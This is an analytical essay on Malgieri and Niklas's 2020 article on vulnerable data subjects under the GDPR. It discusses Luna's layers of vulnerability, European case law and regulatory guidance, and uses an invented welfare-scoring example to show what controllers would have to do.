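# Malgieri and Niklas, “Vulnerable data subjects” (2020)

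## The article and what the GDPR says about vulnerable people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It entered into force in 2016 and has applied since 2018. The law covers everyone whose data an organisation handles and has some special rules for children. It also mentions "vulnerable natural persons" once but does not define them. In *Vulnerable data subjects*, Malgieri and Niklas (2020) asked whom that phrase covers and when a person's vulnerability should change how lawyers interpret the rest of the GDPR.

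Gianclaudio Malgieri was then at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Jędrzej Niklas was at Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture, according to the preprint page the two put online in April 2020. They declare that they contributed equally to every paragraph. PANELFIT, a project under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, paid for the open-access version. “Vulnerable data subjects” came out in July 2020 in volume 37 of *Computer Law & Security Review*, and was written for a special issue on data protection and research. Research ethics addressed vulnerable participants long before the GDPR. The Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki, two standard texts on research with human beings, call for special treatment of groups whom researchers might exploit.

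New technology gave the old idea of vulnerability a new use. Malgieri and Niklas point to systems that infer sexual orientation from photographs, detect anxiety and depression in young children's speech, or predict suicide. Data protection scholars had mostly treated data subjects as if they were all alike, whatever their age, health or social position. Malgieri and Niklas say they have the modest goal of opening a discussion and suggesting some first ways to interpret the law.

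### Who is who in the GDPR, and which parts of it bind

Article 4 of the GDPR defines 26 terms, but "vulnerable" is not one of them. It defines a data subject as any identified or identifiable natural person, so a pensioner, a prisoner and a head of state are all data subjects on the same terms. The controller is the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data, such as an employer with its payroll or a hospital with its patient records.

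The articles of the GDPR create rights and duties. The 173 recitals before them explain the lawmakers' reasons. Courts and regulators use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. For example, under recital 71, a fully automated decision that significantly affects a person "should not concern a child". Article 22, the binding rule on such decisions, contains no specific ban for children, though a lawyer can cite the recital to argue for a strict reading of the article.

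Guidance from regulators has an even weaker legal footing. Until 2018 it came from the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), a group of EU data protection regulators, and since then it has come from the group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Guidelines are meant to make regulators across the EU apply the law in the same way. They do not bind the courts, but they matter in practice because the regulators who agree on them also handle complaints and impose fines.

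### Children, and the words "in particular"

Malgieri and Niklas find that the GDPR refers to vulnerable people only once, in recital 75. The recital is a single long sentence on how processing can endanger people's rights and freedoms. Its list includes discrimination, identity theft, loss of control over one's data, the processing of sensitive data such as health or religion, and profiling. It ends with the processing of data about "vulnerable natural persons, in particular of children", and processing on a large scale.

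Malgieri and Niklas introduce this as a list of risks to consider in a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA), the analysis that controllers must carry out before high-risk processing. Their reading is narrower than the recital, which does not mention DPIAs and directly follows a recital on the general responsibility of every controller. The wider reading would serve their argument better, since it makes vulnerability relevant even where no DPIA is required.

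The GDPR protects children in its articles as well as its recitals. Article 8 applies when an online service relies on a child's consent. That consent is valid from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by a member state, but not below 13. A parent or guardian must give or authorise consent for younger children, and the controller must make reasonable efforts to verify this. Article 12(1) requires clear and plain language, especially in information addressed to a child. "Vulnerable data subjects" gives less attention to two further provisions. Article 6(1)(f) requires a controller that relies on its legitimate interests to weigh them against those of the data subject, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Article 17(1)(f) gives a right to have data erased if an online service collected it on the basis of a child's consent, and recital 65 extends this right to people who are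 now adults.

The recitals also explain the protection of children in terms of what children understand. According to recital 38, children "may be less aware of the risks, consequences and safeguards concerned" and of their rights. The protection is meant especially for marketing, user profiles and services offered directly to children. Recital 58 adds that a child must be able to understand the information easily.

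Malgieri and Niklas infer from the words "in particular" that children are vulnerable and that other people may be too. This reading is hard to fault, because "in particular of children" would make little sense if children were the only vulnerable people. WP29 read "in particular" the same way in Article 35(3), where it introduces examples of high-risk processing, and concluded that the list was not exhaustive.

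The inference shows that people other than children can be vulnerable, but it gives no criterion for identifying them. Malgieri and Niklas consider whether the reasons for protecting children also apply, by analogy, to some adults, and concede that "the answer is not clear". The analogy works for an adult with dementia, who may not grasp what a consent form means. But an employee who understands exactly what the company's monitoring software records, and cannot risk objecting, would have to count as vulnerable for a different reason.

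Other EU laws show that the lawmakers could have been more specific. Malgieri and Niklas cite the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, under which consumers may be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". They also cite the Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, whose article on vulnerable populations names minors, incapacitated people, and pregnant or breastfeeding women, and leaves room for further groups. The GDPR, adopted two years later, has no such list. Its text doesn't settle whether lawmakers left the category open on purpose, which would suit Malgieri and Niklas's reading, or chose to write special rules for children and leave everyone else to the general ones.

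### WP29's wider circle

Regulators supplied the missing reason in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The guidelines list nine criteria for recognising high-risk processing, and the seventh is data about vulnerable data subjects. This criterion is included because of "the increased power imbalance between the data subjects and the data controller", which may leave people unable to easily consent to the processing, oppose it, or use their rights.

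WP29 then lists children, employees and "more vulnerable segments of the population requiring special protection", such as mentally ill people, asylum seekers, the elderly and patients, "etc." The list ends with any case where there is an identifiable imbalance between the positions of the data subject and the controller. WP29 also recognised that these groups can change. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it advised controllers to review an assessment when social conditions change and new groups "become vulnerable to discrimination".

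The idea is older than the GDPR. Malgieri and Niklas trace it to a 2014 WP29 opinion on legitimate interests, written under the previous data protection directive. In it, WP29 told controllers to ask whether the data subject was an employee, a student, a patient or otherwise in an unequal position. Malgieri and Niklas also find other forms of the idea in WP29's later papers. The guidelines on transparency mention people with disabilities and people who have difficulty accessing information. The guidelines on automated decisions mention minority groups and "vulnerable adults", who may be significantly affected by processing that has little effect on most people.

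So the adults who count as vulnerable do so because of guidance, while the binding rules that name a particular group are mostly about children. Malgieri and Niklas go slightly further and write that the GDPR has specific safeguards "only for children". Two provisions qualify that claim, though neither uses the word "vulnerable". Recital 155 confirms that member states and collective agreements may lay down specific rules for employees' data, including the conditions for an employee's consent. Article 9(2)(c) covers people who are physically or legally incapable of consenting, but it does so by permitting the controller to process their sensitive data to protect someone's vital interests.

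The GDPR itself does mention imbalance. Under recital 43, consent should not be a valid ground for processing where there is "a clear imbalance between the data subject and the controller", especially if the controller is a public authority. But that recital is about consent and does not mention vulnerability. Recital 75 mentions vulnerable people when discussing risk, but not imbalance. Regulators linked the two ideas, and Malgieri and Niklas build on that link.

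### Whom does the power test leave out?

The sources give three different thresholds for how much imbalance makes a data subject vulnerable. WP29 explained its criterion by an "increased" imbalance, but ended its list of vulnerable data subjects with any case where an imbalance can be identified. Malgieri and Niklas leave out the word "increased" when they report the test, but under their own threshold a data subject counts as vulnerable when the controller is in a position of "significant power imbalance". They mention possible effects on fundamental rights and a large gap in information, for instance where the controller uses predictive analytics.

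The loosest version covers almost everyone. Most controllers are companies or public bodies, and most of these know more about the processing than the individual does and have more money and better lawyers. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it already excludes many dealings between equals. That leaves few exceptions, such as a village choir with a list of phone numbers or a one-person shop with a rich, well-advised customer. A controller cannot use such a broad category to decide whom to treat with more care.

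WP29 does not seem to have applied its own last item so literally. The guidelines give nine examples of processing and the criteria that may be relevant to each. They list vulnerability for four: a hospital's patient records, employee monitoring, an archive of sensitive data about vulnerable research subjects, and the files of a single doctor or lawyer. They do not list it for the other five: drivers filmed on a highway, people profiled from their public social media posts, people in a national credit or fraud database, subscribers to an online magazine, and customers of a web shop for vintage car parts.

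The missing entries for the magazine and the web shop are easy to accept, since a reader can unsubscribe and a customer can buy elsewhere. They are harder to accept for the drivers and the people in the credit database. WP29 observed that people may find it impossible to avoid monitoring in public places, which is very close to its description of the vulnerable as unable to oppose processing. It also noted that the credit database may keep people from a service or a contract. If a bank can refuse someone a loan because of a file that this person never agreed to, the imbalance is plain. The table lists only "possible" criteria, so a missing entry does not mean that WP29 ruled these people not vulnerable. Still, the pattern suggests that the regulators were thinking of recognisable relationships of dependence, such as patient and hospital or worker and employer, more than of power in general.

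The vagueness did little harm for WP29's purpose, because vulnerability was one of nine criteria and processing generally had to meet two before an assessment became necessary. But a controller and a regulator can easily read the threshold word "significant" differently, and this matters more if vulnerability is to guide the interpretation of the GDPR as a whole, as Malgieri and Niklas want.

The test also misses some people who face a higher risk of damage, because it looks only at the relation between the person and the controller. Suppose that one member of the village choir is hiding from a violent former partner. The choir has no more power over her than over the other singers, and she knows exactly what it does with her number, but a leak could put her life in danger. Malgieri and Niklas write that some data subjects face a higher risk of damage even though their capacity to decide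 is not reduced. Recital 75 can cover them because it is about damage.

### Courts and the EDPB

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has a longer record on the subject. Malgieri and Niklas trace its use of the idea from 1981, when it referred in *Dudgeon* to people who need special protection because of immaturity, mental disability or dependence. The Court later extended the idea to Roma, asylum seekers, people living with HIV and people in severe material deprivation. Malgieri and Niklas also state that the Court never used the idea in relation to private life, privacy or data protection. Their own examples contradict this, because *Dudgeon*, *Chapman* (on the Roma way of life) and *Yordanova* (on the eviction of a Roma settlement) were all cases under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers private and family life and the home. At most,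 the statement could be true of data protection in the narrow sense.

In their recent work on vulnerable people, EU regulators have focused on children. The EDPB promised guidance on "particularly vulnerable data subjects, including children" in its strategy for 2024 to 2027, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children’s data* (2026) reports. Like recital 75, this wording allows for vulnerable people other than children. The guidelines that the Board announced under this heading on 28 January 2026 are about children's data, and it was still working on them on 10 June, according to a press release reproduced in Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*.

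The EDPB's reasons have since broadened. In *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026), it repeats the point about awareness, saying that children do not easily recognise dangers and that they share data without realising it. It also adds two harms, exposure to harmful content and digital traces that can follow a child through life. On *Children*, its page for organisations, the EDPB calls children "among the most vulnerable individuals", which again implies that other people are vulnerable too.

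The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to protect minors. To do so, a platform has to know which users are minors, and finding out means processing more data about everybody. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, the EDPB therefore wants platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and not to store a user's age or age range permanently solely on the basis of the DSA's rule on minors. Identifying mentally ill users would be harder, because the controller would be collecting health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits unless one of its exceptions applies.

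## The two distinctions and the idea of layers

The words "in particular of children" in recital 75 leave room for vulnerable adults but give no way to recognise them. To find one, Malgieri and Niklas turn to political philosophy, feminist legal theory and research ethics, where scholars have debated vulnerability for decades. They sort these debates by two distinctions. The first concerns definition, and whether everyone is vulnerable or only certain people and groups. The second concerns whether vulnerability appears in people's decisions about the processing of their data or in the effects of that processing on them.

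### Everyone, or certain groups

Most legal scholars who write about vulnerability start from the work of Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist. For Fineman, being human means being vulnerable. She objects that lawmakers have designed rights for a rational, self-sufficient individual, and she wants institutions that respond to the dependence everyone experiences. Ranchordas and Beck explain in *Vulnerability* that, on her view, nobody can get rid of vulnerability.

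Ryan Calo, who writes on privacy law, gives a universal account of vulnerability that is closer to data protection. He argues that knowledge about people gives others power over them, and that privacy rights make it harder to discover, create and exploit their weaknesses. Anyone can be vulnerable in this way, because others can gain knowledge about anyone. The argument also implies that people can be more or less vulnerable, since a company with ten years of someone's search history has more to exploit than one with only their postal address. Malgieri and Niklas place Calo on the universal side without discussing this implication, although it points towards the idea of layers, which they prefer.

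The particular approach reserves the word "vulnerable" for people in weaker positions, such as racial minorities, asylum seekers and people with disabilities. It dominates in research, social policy and policing. It is also easy to apply. For example, an ethics committee can quickly check whether a study recruits prisoners.

Critics of the universal approach reply that it hides the violence and exploitation that particular groups suffer. Florencia Luna, the Argentine bioethicist whose theory Malgieri and Niklas adopt, writes in *Vulnerabilidad* (2011) that if middle-class Swedes are as vulnerable as the indigenous peoples of Latin America, a medical study would need the same safeguards for both, and nobody would get special protection. Fineman does not deny that some groups are worse off, or that states should do something about it, but she thinks "vulnerable" is the wrong word for setting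 them apart. This answer defends her theory, but an organisation that handles personal data still has to know which people need more care, whatever they are called.

The main objection to the particular approach is stigma. Luna argues that labels are hard to remove and can lead to discrimination and unjustified paternalism. A group label also covers members who need no help and misses people outside the group who do.

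Malgieri and González Fuster (2022), in *The vulnerable data subject*, add a practical objection, which they call the "Frosties effect". When Kellogg's UK faced limits on sugar in children's cereals, it said that Frosties were not aimed at children. Malgieri and González Fuster see the same response in privacy notices written since the GDPR. Fanta's Belgian notice excluded under-16s from activities based on consent, even if a parent agreed, and TikTok stated in its notice that the service was not for children under 13. They conclude that children now get particularly weak protection. A few notices are weak evidence for that conclusion, though the European Commission also found in its 2020 review that many organisations ignored the presence of children in their data. The problem is not limited to labels, because controllers would have the same reason not to notice a layer of vulnerability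 if it brought costly duties.

### Decisions and outcomes

Malgieri and Niklas call people decisionally vulnerable when they cannot easily understand what happens to their data, consent freely or use their rights. A person can have trouble understanding without being under pressure to consent, or the reverse. For example, a newly arrived refugee may be unable to read a consent form, while someone claiming benefits may understand the form fully but sign it because they need the money for rent.

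People are vulnerable to outcomes when they face a higher risk of harm from the processing, whatever they understood or agreed to. Some people are more likely to suffer discrimination from automated profiling, and some, like the choir member in hiding, would suffer more from a leak. Malgieri and Niklas mention research into sexual orientation in countries where homosexuality is a crime. A gay professor of computer science there might understand the study better than the people running it, but he could still go to prison if the data leaked.

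Children have both forms of vulnerability, and the GDPR does not always make clear which one a rule addresses. Malgieri and González Fuster point to Article 8, which requires parental consent below a certain age without explaining why. The reason may be that younger children know too little to give informed consent, that the imbalance between them and the company is too great, or that the consequences are too serious. Member states had no criterion for choosing the age, and they set it at 13, 14, 15 or 16.

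Researchers who work with human subjects know both ideas. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a systematic review of policy documents, found no single definition of vulnerability, but found that the documents refer to both an increased risk of harm and an inability to give free, informed consent. The difference matters because the remedies differ. A simpler consent form helps the refugee but not the professor, who needs the researchers to collect less data, protect it better or drop the study.

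Manipulation is harder to classify because Malgieri and Niklas count it as an outcome, yet it works by distorting decisions. Their distinction still holds if "decisional" refers only to decisions about the data, such as whether to consent or object. On that reading, a gambler who knowingly accepts tracking and then places a bet because of a well-timed advertisement is vulnerable to the outcome only. If the gambler never understood the tracking, both forms of vulnerability are present and each makes the other worse.

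### From labels to layers

Luna set out her theory in 2009, in reply to American bioethicists who thought that research guidelines counted so many groups as vulnerable that the word was no longer useful. She agreed with their criticism of labelling whole groups but wanted to keep the concept. She proposed identifying, one by one, the layers of vulnerability that particular people have in a particular situation, instead of asking whether a population is vulnerable.

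Luna's main example concerns women. A woman acquires a layer of vulnerability if she lives in a country that does not respect her reproductive rights, but being a woman is not in itself a layer. Education and money may let her avoid some of the consequences. A poor woman in the same country has a further layer, since she may be unable to get emergency contraception. If she is also illiterate, belongs to an indigenous or migrant group or lacks identity papers, she has more layers. Luna used the example again in *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), an interview on the podcast Just Emergencies recorded before Argentina passed its new abortion law in December 2020. The new law illustrates what she means by context, since it could remove a layer from millions of women without any change in the women themselves.

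Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, turned the metaphor into a procedure. She treats layers as dispositions, just as glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A disposition needs a trigger, so the assessor has to identify the conditions that would turn a vulnerability into actual harm and judge how close they are. In the podcast she gives the example of health workers during the Covid-19 pandemic. They are often well educated and have few other layers, but missing or badly used protective equipment could trigger the one they have.

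Some layers also produce others. Luna calls this cascade vulnerability, an idea she took from the bioethicists Wendy Rogers, Catriona Mackenzie and Susan Dodds, who write of "pathogenic" vulnerability. Suppose that a cleaner has no residence permit. Fear of deportation keeps her from refusing her employer's demand for fingerprints, asking what happens to them, or complaining to a regulator. A residence permit would help her more than a better privacy notice, because her immigration status created these three further layers.

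Assessors then rank the layers by how severe and how probable the harm is, paying special attention to cascades. Luna derives three duties from the result: not to make a layer worse, to remove it where possible, and otherwise to reduce it. Protection, safeguards and empowering the people concerned are ways to carry out these duties. If researchers cannot put the necessary protections in place, she considers the study unacceptable in that population. She refuses to supply a fixed classification because people react differently to the same conditions and the conditions change. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study on the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, likewise warns that ethics committees relying on a classification alone can end up ticking boxes and miss how the sources of vulnerability interact.

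Malgieri and Niklas summarise Luna's theory as a reconciliation in which all individuals are vulnerable, but some have more layers than others. Ranchordas and Beck also read Luna as building on the universal approach. In her 2011 text, however, Luna accepts a critic's remark that on her view not everyone is vulnerable. She grants that all humans are fragile and finite, but rejects this as the relevant idea for research ethics because it makes vulnerability seem natural and distracts from the situation at hand. She may have softened since, as in her 2019 paper she sets out to clarify how her analysis includes other definitions.

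On Luna's 2011 account, an assessor can find that some participants in a study have no relevant layer and conclude that they are not vulnerable in it. In the version that Malgieri and Niklas use, everyone is vulnerable to some degree, so the controller has to decide how many layers, or how serious a layer, should make a difference. Their article does not give a threshold, and its test of a "significant" power imbalance between controller and data subject does not supply a clear one.

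### Layers and the GDPR's idea of risk

Malgieri and Niklas link layers to the GDPR through Article 24, which requires controllers to take measures suited to the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and to "risks of varying likelihood and severity" for people's rights and freedoms. Article 25, on data protection by design, repeats the phrase and also lets controllers consider the state of the art and the cost. Luna ranks layers by the harmfulness of their effects and by their probability. Malgieri and Niklas find these criteria "perfectly in line" with the GDPR's severity and likelihood. They conclude that the GDPR's approach to risk suggests a layered analysis, in which everyone is potentially vulnerable but at different levels and in different contexts.

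The match is real, but almost any risk assessment uses severity and likelihood, including an insurer's assessment of house fires. They also fit rival accounts of vulnerability. Malgieri and González Fuster quote the bioethicists Doris Schroeder and Eugenijus Gefenas, who define being vulnerable as facing a significant probability of identifiable harm while substantially lacking the means to protect oneself. That definition includes both likelihood and harm, but no layers. A group-based approach could also assess how likely and how severe harm would be for asylum seekers as a whole.

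The dates don't suggest borrowing either, since lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016 and Luna published her procedure for ranking layers in 2019. Malgieri and Niklas cite her 2009 paper for the two criteria, but the page number they give fits only her 2019 paper. The distinctive parts of her theory, the triggers and cascades, have no counterpart in the wording of Article 24.

When the GDPR sets a binding rule for a vulnerable group, it defines the group by a label. In a country that keeps the age limit at 16, a 15-year-old who writes software cannot give valid consent under Article 8 to an online service's use of her data, while a 16-year-old who has never read a privacy notice can. The rule distinguishes them by age alone, whatever other layers of vulnerability they have. The GDPR's open clauses on risk permit a layered reading, but its most specific rule departs from it.

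The match is also closer for vulnerability to outcomes than for decisional vulnerability. Suppose a wealthy man with dementia signs a consent form he does not understand, for a harmless survey with excellent security. The risk of damage is tiny, but that does not make his consent more valid, because the GDPR's conditions for consent do not relax as risk falls. Malgieri and Niklas could reply that recital 75 also lists being prevented from exercising control over one's data as a risk. This brings decisions back into the risk assessment, but it doesn't make the validity of consent a matter of degree.

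The argument succeeds as a claim that layers are compatible with the GDPR, which is mostly how Malgieri and Niklas present it. They say the GDPR is open to both the universal and the particular approach, and in their conclusion they argue for using its open clauses. They also leave the relationship between layers and risk assessment for later work.

### Vulnerable people in other European law

Malgieri and Niklas support their reading by surveying how European law outside data protection treats vulnerable people. They find that when the European Court of Human Rights calls a group vulnerable, the state may have to take active steps for the group's members, harm to them weighs more when judges decide whether a measure was proportionate, and the state has less discretion.

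Malgieri and Niklas use *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001) as their example of active steps. The applicant was a Roma woman who lived in a caravan on her own land without planning permission. The Court held that, because Roma were vulnerable, authorities should give "some special consideration" to their needs and way of life, both in planning rules and in individual decisions. It still ruled against her, which the article does not mention.

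In *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011), Russia had refused a man a residence permit because he had HIV. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state needs "very weighty reasons" for restricting the rights of a vulnerable group such as people with HIV, and ruled in his favor.

*Kiyutin* is further evidence against the claim that the Court never used vulnerability in cases about private life, because the Court applied the ban on discrimination there together with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Even a narrower claim about personal data would be doubtful. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a dating advertisement with a 12-year-old boy's details, and the Court referred to his vulnerability because of his age when it treated the matter as one of private life. *Dudgeon*, a case about the criminalisation of sex between men, is an awkward starting point because the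 Court mentioned people in need of special protection there as a reason a state may give for restricting private conduct.

These judgments fit the particular approach at least as well as they fit the idea of layers. The Court spoke of Roma as a minority and of people with HIV as a group. Malgieri and Niklas rely on one judge's partly dissenting opinion for the idea that vulnerability comes in degrees. In that opinion, from *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), András Sajó objected to the majority's treatment of asylum seekers in general as a vulnerable group.

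Consumer law shows a similar tension. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally judges a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer. If the practice is likely to affect a clearly identifiable group of particularly vulnerable consumers, and the trader could have foreseen this, the directive uses the average member of that group instead. This gives more protection but still relies on an average. The gradual view comes from later work. A 2016 study for the European Commission described consumer vulnerability as having several dimensions, shaped by personal characteristics, behaviour, circumstances and the market. It found that age or gender can increase vulnerability in some dimensions but not in others.

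The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 is the best evidence for the distinction between decisions and outcomes, because it covers both. Article 10 requires authorities to give vulnerable populations specific consideration when assessing a trial, but doesn't specify whether the concern is consent or harm. Under Recital 31, which is about consent, investigators should watch for economic disadvantage or dependence on an institution that could influence a person's decision. Recital 15 encourages research on frail and older people so that medicine does not neglect them, since being excluded from research also harms them.

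Malgieri and Niklas treat the rules on minors, incapacitated adults, and pregnant or breastfeeding women as rules about consent. That is right for the first two groups. Article 33, on pregnant and breastfeeding women, includes a ban on financial inducements, but it mainly limits the risks of a trial in relation to its benefits. Most of these women can decide for themselves. The rule is a clear example of lawmakers protecting adults with full capacity because they, or their children, could suffer greater harm, and describing it that way would have better supported the article's argument.

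Malgieri and Niklas conclude from their survey that EU law has no single definition of vulnerable people and that what counts as vulnerable depends heavily on context. Their examples range from migrant workers to car passengers, whom a 1990 directive on motor insurance called a "vulnerable category of potential victims". The same person can therefore count as vulnerable under one law but not another. Within each law, however, lawmakers usually name a category of vulnerable people rather than assess each person's layers of vulnerability.

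### Gender and the "average" data subject

Malgieri and González Fuster test the scheme on women, whom regulators sometimes label vulnerable. In 2020 the Spanish data protection authority wrote of "the more vulnerable collectives, like children and women". Its Polish counterpart's list of high-risk processing included classification by age or gender as a basis for offers that may affect people's rights. Malgieri and González Fuster conclude that women should not count as vulnerable data subjects just because they are women.

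Empirical work supports them to a point. In the Commission's 2016 study, women more often had problems comparing deals for energy, online services and finance. Men were slightly more likely to do nothing when they had a problem, and to overpay because they could not use certain payment methods. A blanket label would hide both findings. Malgieri and González Fuster illustrate a contextual description with a woman in precarious work for a food delivery platform, whose employer asks for her consent to access health data on her phone. Her vulnerability comes from the insecure job, the employer's power and the sensitivity of the data, as well as any effects of her gender.

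Their second question is whom the law compares vulnerable people with. The GDPR has no explicit "average data subject", but its reliance on information and consent presupposes someone who reads notices and weighs risks. Malgieri and González Fuster argue that this person was implicitly male, while women appeared mainly as people who needed protection from the effects of processing. In the terms of the 2020 article, their claim is that regulators saw women's vulnerability in outcomes and assumed the capable decision-maker was a man. The evidence for that assumption is thin. It consists largely of a drawing in a 1998 Commission handbook and the masculine pronouns in the 1995 directive, which they admit were common at the time, whereas the GDPR uses "he or she".

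Malgieri and Niklas's treatment of "average" and "vulnerable" as two ends of a range is more useful for the theory. A person can therefore move along the range as circumstances change, and can be near one end in understanding and near the other in risk of harm. They also contrast the vulnerable with the powerful, such as a controller able to exploit a weakness, and with the resilient, who face the same situation with less risk.

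People can also lose protection as they move along the range. Malgieri and González Fuster call this "contextual invalidation" and illustrate it with a complaint lodged in Austria. A 15-year-old asked a company for access to his data, and the company demanded proof of his parents' consent, his birth certificate and a copy of their identity card. He pointed out that under Austrian law he could consent from the age of 14, and complained. The authority that decided the case saw no reason for the company to request the documents, but declined to rule on whether the request broke the GDPR. It reasoned that, because the boy knew his rights so well, the risk of his handing over the documents was only hypothetical.

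Malgieri and González Fuster reject this reasoning and insist that a contextual approach must come with strong protection for everyone, including those who seem less vulnerable. The condition is sensible, but it qualifies their case against labels. They call the group-based protection of children "ineffective and useless", yet a firm rule that children get special care whatever they know would have helped this boy. A controller or regulator who is allowed to look for layers may fail to find them, and a fixed category makes that failure less likely.

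## What the reading would require of controllers and regulators

If vulnerability comes in layers, a controller has to look for those layers before it collects any data. Malgieri and Niklas derive this requirement from the risk-based duty in Article 24 of the GDPR. They conclude that the controller must evaluate people's layers of vulnerability before choosing a legal basis for the processing, and then adapt its safeguards to what it finds.

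In an invented example, a welfare office scores each application for housing benefit on how likely it is to contain errors or fraud. The office withholds payment from people with high scores until an official has checked their papers. Tomas, a retired builder, reads the official language poorly, but his pension is the same every month, so his score is low. Ines, a freelance accountant, understands such models well, but her income varies a lot, which raises her score. She has no savings, so she could lose her home if she went a month without the benefit. Both depend on the office for their rent. Tomas also has a layer of decisional vulnerability, while Ines is also vulnerable to outcomes.

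### Choosing a legal basis

Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Malgieri and Niklas argue that it should not be valid when the person is decisionally vulnerable. They rely on recital 43, which concerns clear imbalances between controllers and data subjects, and on WP29's guidelines on consent. The guidelines extend this concern to employment and to cases where refusing would seriously disadvantage the person. The welfare office therefore cannot rely on consent from either applicant. Ines knows what she would be agreeing to, but refusing would seriously disadvantage her, as it would Tomas.

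Malgieri and Niklas add that clearer information can sometimes make up for decisional vulnerability. An interpreter could make Tomas's consent informed, but not free.

In 2019, the EDPB similarly advised against using consent as the legal basis for processing clinical trial data where participants are ill, socially disadvantaged or dependent on an institution. Their agreement to take part in the trial is a separate requirement and still applies. The EU's Court of Justice has since been more cautious about treating consent as invalid because of a power imbalance. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that a company's dominant position does not by itself prevent users from consenting validly, but is an important factor, and that the company must prove consent was free.

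When the danger lies in outcomes, Malgieri and Niklas consider consent possible and even advisable. They rely on a 2013 WP29 opinion that controllers should in principle reuse data about health, children or "other vulnerable individuals" only with consent. They read the opinion as addressing harms such as discrimination, but its list includes children, whom the GDPR protects mainly because they understand less. WP29 seems to have wanted an extra requirement for delicate data of every kind, without distinguishing risks in people's decisions from risks in outcomes. The advice is still sensible for well-informed adults, who can judge whether to run a serious risk. But consent does not reduce the risk, so the controller would need other safeguards as well.

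A controller that cannot use consent needs another legal basis, such as its own legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the rights of the people whose data it processes. Malgieri and Niklas cite WP29's advice to consider the balance of power and the effect of the processing "on particular individuals" in this weighing. If the rights of vulnerable people outweigh the controller's interests, the processing should not start. A private lender that scored Tomas and Ines would have to do this weighing, and the harm to Ines would count against using a model that wrongly treats irregular income as a sign of dishonesty.

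The welfare office cannot use this basis, because Article 6(1) excludes it for public authorities performing their tasks. Malgieri and Niklas do not mention the exclusion. The office would normally rely on a public task with a basis in law, and Article 6(3) requires that law to be proportionate to its aim. The legislature therefore does much of the weighing, even though the office may have more power over its applicants than most companies have over their customers.

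Malgieri and Niklas also do not discuss Article 21, which gives weight to one person's circumstances more directly. It lets people cite their particular situation to object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. Ines could write a strong objection, but Tomas might never learn that he has the right to object.

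### Clearer information

Article 12 requires controllers to use plain language. Under WP29's transparency guidelines, a controller that knows vulnerable people use its service, or aims the service at them, should also take their vulnerabilities into account when deciding how to inform them. Malgieri and Niklas infer that information for people with reduced understanding may have to be easy for every recipient to grasp.

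The guidelines make this extra care depend on what the controller knows, which again rewards companies for not knowing who their users are. A welfare office can hardly claim ignorance, since it knows some applicants read poorly. It could offer Tomas a spoken explanation in his own language. Ines would instead need to be told that variations in income raise the score.

### The impact assessment

Malgieri and Niklas write that Article 35 requires a DPIA for high-risk processing, "including the case where the data subjects can be considered vulnerable". This overstates the guidance of the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), which usually looks for a second criterion besides vulnerability. The two-criterion rule is only indicative, as PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?* explains. WP29 accepted that one criterion may sometimes be enough, and it thought that a single doctor's patient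 files probably need no DPIA, although they meet two.

The welfare office needs a DPIA whether or not its applicants are vulnerable, because Article 35(3) requires one whenever a controller evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the result. Vulnerability matters more for what goes into the assessment than for whether one is required.

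Under Article 35(7), the controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. The office would have to ask, for example, whether checking a random sample of applications would work as well as scoring them all. It would then ask how scoring could hurt people like Tomas and Ines. Tomas may miss a deadline because he could not read the letter. If the model treats missed deadlines as a warning sign, his trouble with reading leads to a suspicion of fraud, which Luna calls a cascade. Ines risks a wrong score and a delay that would harm her.

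Malgieri and Niklas want each measure to address a particular risk. They suggest special forms of consent or information for decisional vulnerability, and regular audits where people may suffer discrimination. In the example, the office could drop missed deadlines from the model, test how often the model wrongly flags people with irregular incomes, and keep paying applicants while checking them.

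The controller chooses these measures, and Malgieri and Niklas admit that the rules may look like blank provisions that depend on the controller's will. They hope that codes of conduct, certification and guidelines from DPAs will narrow the choice. But codes and certification schemes are voluntary, and guidelines do not bind the courts. Some public bodies can also avoid the DPIA. Under Article 35(10), the office may not need its own if the law that authorises the scoring regulates it specifically and lawmakers assessed the impact when they passed that law.

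### Asking the people concerned

Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives on the planned processing, but only "where appropriate". Malgieri and Niklas trace this qualification to the drafting, when the Commission proposed mandatory consultation and members of Parliament objected in an amendment that it would burden controllers disproportionately. Lawmakers considered a general duty and decided against it, which weakens the case for a strict reading.

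WP29's DPIA guidelines restored some of the force of Article 35(9) GDPR. A controller that does not seek people's views must justify that decision, and one that goes against their views must document why. The guidelines mention surveys of future customers as one method. An online survey by the welfare office would probably reach Ines but not Tomas. Because Article 35(9) also covers representatives, the office could hear about his difficulties from an advice centre for migrants or pensioners.

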